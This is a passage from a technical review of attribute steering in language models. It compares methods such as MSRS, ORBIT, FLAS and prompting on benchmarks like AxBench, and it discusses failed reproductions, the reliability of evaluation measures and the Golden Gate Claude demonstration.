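| Both, plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, orthogonalised | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, orthogonalised and set to a target | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Suppressing sycophancy removes more than half of the model's warmth, and adding the warmth vector restores very little of it. Orthogonalising the two directions recovers about a third of the loss. Ogasawara and colleagues attribute the remaining loss partly to a real link between the traits.

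Geometry may explain why such pairs are hard to combine. Moving one unit up along one direction and one unit down along another takes a total push of 1.4 units if the directions are perpendicular, but 3.9 if their cosine is 0.87. Ogasawara and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between the vectors for two other traits, coordinating with other AI systems and seeking power.

The method describes each activation by one coordinate per attribute and steers by changing these coordinates. In the published formulas, changing one coordinate adds a multiple of that attribute's original vector, as plain vector addition does. The improvement must therefore come from how much the method changes each coordinate.

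Ogasawara and colleagues also prove that the order of the steps makes no difference in their coordinates. Order doesn't matter for plain addition either, but it can matter for methods that move an activation to a target position. Suppose two directions have a cosine of 0.5 and the user wants to be at position 1 on both. Starting from zero, the first step moves the activation to 1 on the first direction, which also puts it at 0.5 on the second. The second step adds the missing 0.5 on the second direction, which raises the first position to 1.25. If the steps are reversed, the second position ends up at 1.25 instead.

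The ORBIT experiments show the same problem in generated text. When Ghasemi and colleagues rotated Llama 3.2 3B's activations toward empathy and then toward sycophancy, the empathy score stayed at 6.75, the same as without steering. In the reverse order, it rose to 7.31. Sycophancy stayed near 2 in both orders. A single joint rotation raised empathy to 8.75 and sycophancy to 3.44, with coherence at 90.

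### One to ten trained subspaces

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*, combined up to ten attributes with a system called MSRS, first released in 2025. MSRS keeps the language model frozen but trains the part that steers it. It gives each attribute its own set of directions inside the model, adds a shared set for what the attributes have in common, and trains a small network to weight them. The total size of these sets is called the *rank*.

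The ten attributes are broader than tones or sentiments. They include truthfulness, refusing harmful requests, school maths and following instructions. For each attribute and each count, Jiang and colleagues trained the system on five random groups containing that attribute and averaged its results. Some of the scores for Llama 3 8B are:

| Attributes | Rank | AlpacaEval win rate | Truthfulness | School maths | Coherence (0–4) |
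|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.12 | 36.6% | 70.3 | 3.41 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.35 | 43.5% | 75.2 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.36 | 43.1% | 74.5 | 3.96 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.37 | 39.6% | 73.7 | 3.93 |
| 5 | 17 | 0.26 | 38.7% | 72.4 | 3.85 |
| 8 | 21 | 0.12 | 37.9% | 71.7 | 3.60 |
| 10 | 24 | 0.08 | 36.9% | 70.1 | 3.47 |

The average over all ten attributes peaks when two or three are combined, then declines, and most of the gain is gone by nine or ten. Truthfulness and maths are at their best with one attribute.

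Of these measures, AlpacaEval again comes closest to measuring content fidelity. But following instructions is itself one of the ten attributes, and every group used for that column includes it. The fall from 0.37 to 0.08 therefore shows that a target attribute weakens when combined with others. It doesn't show how much steering toward ten unrelated styles would harm the answers. A separate helpfulness rating, which covers the relevance of the response, hardly changed, at 3.76 out of 4 without steering, 3.89 at its best and 3.79 with ten attributes.

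Jiang and colleagues blame the drop in scores on interference in the shared directions, where strong attributes such as refusal overpower weak ones. They calculate their measure of interference from that same drop, so it can't confirm this explanation. The change in rank could also explain the drop. The rank grows from 4 to 24, which makes the total intervention larger, but the number of directions per attribute falls from 4 to 2.4. Holding either the rank or the number of directions per attribute constant would have helped separate the effect of adding attributes from the effect of changing the intervention's size.

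### Which counts are comparable

A count of three means something different in each of these studies:

| Experiment | What counts as one | Counts | What else changes with the count | Closest measure of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi and PPLM | a classifier signal | 1, 3 | how rare the wanted texts are | none |
| BOLT | a numerical target | 1–40 | which features are in play | none |
| Addition and ORBIT | a steering vector | 1–5 | strength, retuned each time | coherence, including response to the question |
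| MSRS | a trained set of directions | 1–10 | rank and training data | AlpacaEval win rate |

The soundest comparisons are between methods that combine the same number of attributes in the same study, such as ORBIT and addition with two attributes. Comparing different numbers of attributes within a study is reasonable for BOLT, which has an unsteered score for each number, and for addition and ORBIT up to three attributes. It is also reasonable to compare GeDi's control and perplexity with one attribute and with three. The MSRS curve describes that system as it grows and doesn't isolate the effect of the number of attributes.

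Studies can disagree about how many attributes even a single system can combine. Jiang and colleagues report that MSRS, steering three attributes on HelpSteer, a set of rated answers, raised Llama 3 8B's helpfulness from 3.76 to 3.89 and its coherence from 3.41 to 3.96. Ghasemi and colleagues reran the released code on the same model, with 500 HelpSteer prompts and their own judging set-up, and found that helpfulness fell from 3.47 to 3.26 and coherence from 3.68 to 3.48.

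## Comparative evaluations, human ratings and released systems

Other systems besides MSRS have given different results when another team ran them. Two kinds of comparison use the same prompts and scoring for many methods. One covers systems from 2019 to 2023, and the other compares steering vectors with plain written instructions.

### Twelve systems on the same prompts

Lorandi and Belz searched an archive of language-processing papers in September 2023 and found 110 that proposed a new way to control generated text. Of these, 44 controlled sentiment, topic or required words, and only ten had public code and trained models. They dropped two because the topics didn't match the others', then added two chat models and two well-known older systems.

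Using the settings its developers used, each system wrote three continuations for each of 35 openings from the PPLM experiments, 5,000 neutral web openings, 1,571 story openings and 625 captions. The table shows how often the continuations had the intended sentiment or topic, averaged over three classifiers.

| System | Sentiment | Topic | Seconds per text (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG (trained prefixes) | 92.6% | 84.3% | 0.4 |
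| DisCup (trained prompts) | 91.5% | – | 0.5 |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% | 2.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction only | 90.7% | 55.6% | 1.9 |
| Falcon 40B, instruction only | 79.8% | 45.9% | 1.4 |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% | 37.4 |
| BOLT | 63.6% | – | 22.8 |
| CAT-PAW | 61.1% | 62.0% | 14.7 |
| DExperts | 50.4% | – | 0.2 |
| CTRL (trained from scratch) | – | 40.6% | – |

The topic column is not an entirely fair comparison. PPLM and CAT-PAW had word lists only for science and technology, the easiest of the four topics for every system, so their scores can't be compared with the rest. The four topic names come from AG News, a news collection used to train all three topic classifiers. A prompt asking a chat model for a text with "World topic" doesn't specify that this means international news. World and business were indeed the weakest topics for every system except Prior CTG and GeDi.

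Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised systems beat general-purpose models. For sentiment, the lead over Llama 2 is two points, and both chat models date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current chat models. The comparison also has no human ratings or measure of relevance, so it can't show which systems' text stayed relevant to the openings they were given.

### From one keyword to all four

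For required words, each text had to include four related words, such as "meteor", "planet", "satellite" and "astronaut".

| System | At least one word | All four words |
|---|---|---|
| C BART | 100% | 100% |
| BOLT | 99.0% | 26.7% |
| Llama 2, instruction only | 89.8% | 27.6% |
| Llama 2, with two examples | 62.5% | 17.7% |
| Falcon, instruction only | 63.6% | 28.8% |
| Falcon, with two examples | 77.1% | 27.0% |

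C BART succeeds because it was trained for this task. It starts from a text that already contains the keywords and fills in words around them. BOLT, the only method here that steers a frozen model, took almost five minutes per text, so Lorandi and Belz ran it on only the 35 PPLM openings.

BOLT and Falcon produce texts with all four requested words at similar rates, 26.7% for BOLT and 28.8% for Falcon without examples, but they fail differently. If each word had an independent 68% chance of appearing in a BOLT text, 99% of texts would have at least one word and 22% would have all four, close to the measured rate. BOLT therefore seems to include each word about two thirds of the time, with little connection between them. The same calculation for Falcon without examples predicts that fewer than 1% of texts would have all four words, far below the measured rate, and 36% had none. Falcon tends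 to follow the request completely or ignore it. A user could generate several texts with either system and keep a complete one, but this would be slow with BOLT, which takes five minutes per text.

Combining a sentiment with a topic caused a similar drop. Prior CTG averaged 75.2% over the two attributes, but only 53.9% of its texts had both.

### Differences from the original results

For six systems, Lorandi and Belz could set their results beside published ones on the same openings. This gave eight pairs of scores, and five of the eight were lower in the rerun. Among the four systems tested for sentiment on the PPLM openings, BOLT fell from second place to last:

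| System | Original | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| BOLT | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| PPLM | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW | 52.1% | 65.2% |

Old and new scores correlated at only 0.31 across all eight pairs. Lorandi and Belz suggest that published claims may substantially misrepresent what the systems can do.

Much of that low correlation comes from DExperts, which scored 95.4% in its original paper and 50.5% in the rerun. Half the texts were meant to be positive and half negative, so a system whose steering did nothing, or always pushed the same way, would score about 50%. The Air-Decoding team had also rerun DExperts and got 94.7%, so a fault in the later rerun seems more likely than a method that doesn't work. Without the two DExperts scores, the correlation rises to about 0.74.

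The result for Multi CTG, the earlier map-based system from Gu and colleagues, looks suspicious for the same reason. It hit the right sentiment in 50.1% of texts, the right topic in 24.9% and both in 12.5%, which is about what guessing would give with two sentiments and four topics. Gu and colleagues had measured an average accuracy of 87%.

Excluding these two cases, individual scores still rose or fell by 2 to 27 points. A five-point lead in a single paper's table is therefore weak evidence that one method controls text better than another.

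### Steering against a written instruction

AxBench tests whether steering is worthwhile when one can simply prompt the model instead. Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. For each concept, the steered model answered ten general instructions at 14 steering strengths. They picked the strength that worked best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five.

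For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote a short instruction to bring in the concept, and this instruction was placed before the user's request. Prompting had no strength setting to tune, so the procedure, if anything, favoured steering.

These are the scores at layer 20, on the scale from 0 to 2 that combines concept, instruction and fluency:

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
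| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning of activations) | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small added matrices) | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Mean difference | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

A zero for concept, instruction or fluency makes the combined score zero, so a method would score 0.178 if about 9% of its answers earned full marks and the rest got a zero on at least one of the three. In practice many answers were surely middling, but the low score suggests that a plain mean-difference vector rarely managed all three.

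Raising the steering strength lowered the instruction score for every method. The concept score mostly kept rising in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell, so past some strength both scores were falling. At a given instruction score, ReFT-r1 had a higher concept score than any other steering method.

When Wu and colleagues used the mean-difference direction to detect concepts in text, it did slightly better than asking a language model, so a poor representation of the concept does not explain why steering fails here. A direction can detect a concept well and still steer badly when added to the activations. This fits the earlier finding that such vectors carry unrelated content, which does less harm to detection than to writing.

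The larger model followed written instructions much better than the smaller one, but steering improved less in absolute terms. Two sizes of one model family are too few to show that the gap keeps growing with model size.

### Newer methods and a wider set of side effects

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, report a steering method, FLAS, that beats prompting on AxBench. It replaces the fixed vector with a small trained network, which reads a description of the concept and the current activations h and proposes a direction v. FLAS takes N steps:

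next h = h + (T/N) · v(h, t, concept)

where T is the control strength and t tracks how far along the process is. The direction can change after each step and differ from token to token. With three steps the score was 1.015 on Gemma-2 2B, and with one step it was 0.837.

These scores are for concepts the network had not seen in training. Prompting scored 0.762 on the same concepts. On the 9B model, the lead over prompting is smaller, at 1.113 to 1.091. That difference may be noise, since the 95% interval around the 2B score spans about 0.09. Jin and colleagues also found that the instruction and fluency scores stayed high as T rose, while those of three older methods collapsed.

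Yang and colleagues retested FLAS as one of 23 methods and got a much less favorable result. The table shows results for Gemma-2 2B on English instructions and 50 concepts. All changes are relative to the unsteered model, on scales from 0 to 2, and the last column divides the second by the first.

| Method | Concept gained | Instruction relevance lost | Fluency lost | Relevance lost per point of concept |
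|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, tailored to the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Prompting, fixed wording | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.84 |

FLAS gains slightly more of the concept than tailored prompting but loses six times as much relevance. Part of the difference from the original paper probably comes from training. Yang and colleagues used 500 concepts, and Jin and colleagues found that FLAS needs between 1,900 and 5,500 to overtake prompting. But in the original tests, a smaller training set mainly weakened the concept and left the instruction score about the same, so training set size doesn't explain the lost relevance. I don't see a way to settle the cause from the published figures.

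A-PSR, from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), is the strongest method in the table. It learns to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, and a gate adjusts the steering strength at each token. It has a higher combined AxBench score than tailored prompting but loses more than four times as much relevance.

The combined score allows this because it favours balance between the marks. An answer's score rises from 0 to 1.5 when its concept mark rises from 0 to 2, even if its instruction mark falls from 2 to 1. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength by this score, as AxBench does, which means accepting a good deal of lost relevance. A lower strength would suit anyone who cares more about the answer than the concept.

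They also averaged eleven kinds of side effect, including changes in maths, general knowledge, social bias and refusals. On both models, any steering method that expressed the concept more than tailored prompting also caused more side effects. Steering can still be useful when someone wants more of the concept than a prompt produces and accepts the side effects. Bas and Novak also found that steered answers were less relevant than prompted ones.

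The losses were larger when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. Researchers had still built the interventions from the original training data. For the mean-difference vector, the concept gain stayed at 0.31 but the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61. Eleven of the thirteen methods with comparable results, including prompting, lost more relevance in the other languages. A steering strength tuned on one kind of input can therefore be too high for another, even when the concept still appears in the output.

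*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tests each method at one fixed setting across scenarios, measuring control, general ability and robustness. This is closer to how a product would run than AxBench's approach, which picks the best steering strength for each concept.

### Were the sparse autoencoders badly labelled?

The low scores of sparse autoencoders on AxBench may partly reflect poor labels. Their features came with automatically generated descriptions, which Wu and colleagues say often pick out particular words and miss broader ideas. If the description is wrong, a feature will fail even if it steers perfectly toward its real subject.

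In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features of Gemma-2 9B with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" was labelled "baseball". After removing rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, they kept the 50 best matches per site.

With these labels, steering came close to AxBench's result for LoRA on several of the sites. Prompting also improved, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to follow than an automatic description of a feature, and it stayed ahead of steering. The relabelling closed most of the gap in concept scores, so the remaining gap in the combined score must come mostly from weaker relevance or fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

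They also present choosing a separate strength for each feature as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues describe doing the same for each concept. Better labels and a favourable selection of features are therefore more likely causes of the improvement. Choosing each strength on 15 instructions instead of five may also have helped.

### How far the measures can be trusted

The choice of classifier can change which system ranks first. In Lorandi and Belz's sentiment test, GeDi ranked first under two classifiers, at 95.0% and 97.6%, but scored 81.0% under the third, which ranked Prior CTG first. The team that built Prior CTG also built the third classifier, but the topic results suggest that it isn't biased towards their system, since Prior CTG got the lowest of its three topic scores from the same team's topic classifier. GeDi's lower sentiment score may instead be due to the third classifier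 failing to recognise positive text. It missed 27% of the positive reviews in a labelled set, and GeDi was already weaker at positive text.

Perplexity and SLOR also disagree. In the sentiment test, Falcon without examples had an average perplexity of 1,911 and PPLM had 30, but their SLOR scores were nearly equal, at 12.7 and 12.9. Without the chat models, the two measures ranked the systems almost identically. Lorandi and Belz attribute the disagreement to SLOR's correction for rare words. Averaging may also contribute. Because perplexity is an exponential, a few strange texts can greatly raise its average while hardly changing the average SLOR. For example, perplexities of 20 and 20,000 average about 10,000, but averaging their logarithms, as SLOR in effect does, corresponds to a perplexity of about 630.

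Repetitive text can score well on both perplexity and SLOR. CTRL had the best perplexity and SLOR in the topic test, but only 8.5% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with at least 59% for every other system. Repetition also caused ZeroGen's low perplexity at its strongest setting.

Perplexity agrees with human ratings only some of the time. In the Air-Decoding study, it ranked five sentiment systems for fluency in the same order as people did, but its rank correlation with their topicality ratings was only 0.1. In the PPLM study, raters noticed a clear drop in fluency that perplexity did not reflect. Perplexity may therefore be a fair guide to large differences in fluency between systems, but it is close to useless for judging content.

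Lorandi and Belz cite a 2023 study by Colombo and colleagues in which automatic measures often agreed more with one another than with people, so agreement among these measures is less reassuring than it seems. CLIP scores are also less reliable when CLIP steers the text, as ConZIC's rising scores for rewritten human captions showed.

Using a language model as the judge at least measures the right thing, since it can check the answer against the instruction. But in AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples and steering prompts as well as judging the results, and it may rate text that came from its own prompts more highly. SteerScope provides a partial check on this bias, because Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write the examples and prompts and GPT-4o-mini only as the judge. Prompting kept its advantage, so this bias is unlikely to explain the main result.

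Jørgensen and Hansen ran a small trial in which Danish undergraduates rated steered texts. The students gave somewhat higher marks than the model judge, GPT-4o-mini, on some scales. The trial showed no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another, but it was too small to rule this out. While reading the outputs, Jørgensen and Hansen also found texts that fitted the label, or came very close, but received a concept mark of 0. Such errors would lower any method's score, though probably most for features with vague labels.

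Some of the lost relevance could come from the training examples rather than from steering itself. AxBench's template for writing these examples includes an instruction to relate the response to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent", so a method trained on them may learn to interrupt its answers. Better examples might reduce the loss.

### Golden Gate Claude and access to released models

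In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model in which one internal feature representing the Golden Gate Bridge was amplified. The bridge then appeared in answers to unrelated questions. Such answers would score high on AxBench's concept scale and often low on its instruction scale.

Wu and colleagues explain that Anthropic's work on feature steering mostly uses *clamping*, which holds one sparse-autoencoder feature at a fixed value for every token. If a feature for a bridge reaches 10 in text about the bridge and is 0 in a question about tax, clamping it at 50 adds 50 units of the feature's direction to each token of the tax question, but only 40 to tokens where the feature is already at 10. Clamping therefore changes the model's activations most where the text is about something else.

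On Gemma-2, clamping did worse than adding the feature's direction, with an average AxBench score of 0.088 against 0.165. Clamping improved on the larger model, so these results may not apply to a model as large as Claude. Golden Gate Claude was also a demonstration, with one feature chosen to be striking. It shows that an amplified feature can intrude on unrelated answers in a widely used model, but we can't infer from it how often this would happen at a milder setting.

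Anthropic followed it later in 2024 with *Evaluating Feature Steering*, a study of social bias by Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues. Wu and colleagues cite the study among earlier findings that stronger steering harms a model's abilities, consistent with their own curves. Yang and colleagues cite it to show that steering one concept can unintentionally change others, so a user who turned down one bias might change the model's answers on another subject without noticing.

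Outside researchers can run such tests only on models whose activations they can change. AxBench and SteerScope therefore use Gemma-2, whose weights are public, and test models no larger than 9 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues add one newer model, Qwen3 4B, on which FLAS scored 0.960.

A company can let customers steer a model without releasing its weights, but the controls it offers limit what they can do. A setting that adds a fixed amount to the logits of chosen tokens can implement a crude word list, but not FUDGE or GeDi, which need new scores after every token. It also gives no access to the layers where a steering vector acts. Evidence on how steering affects relevance in the largest closed models therefore has to come mainly from the companies that run them.
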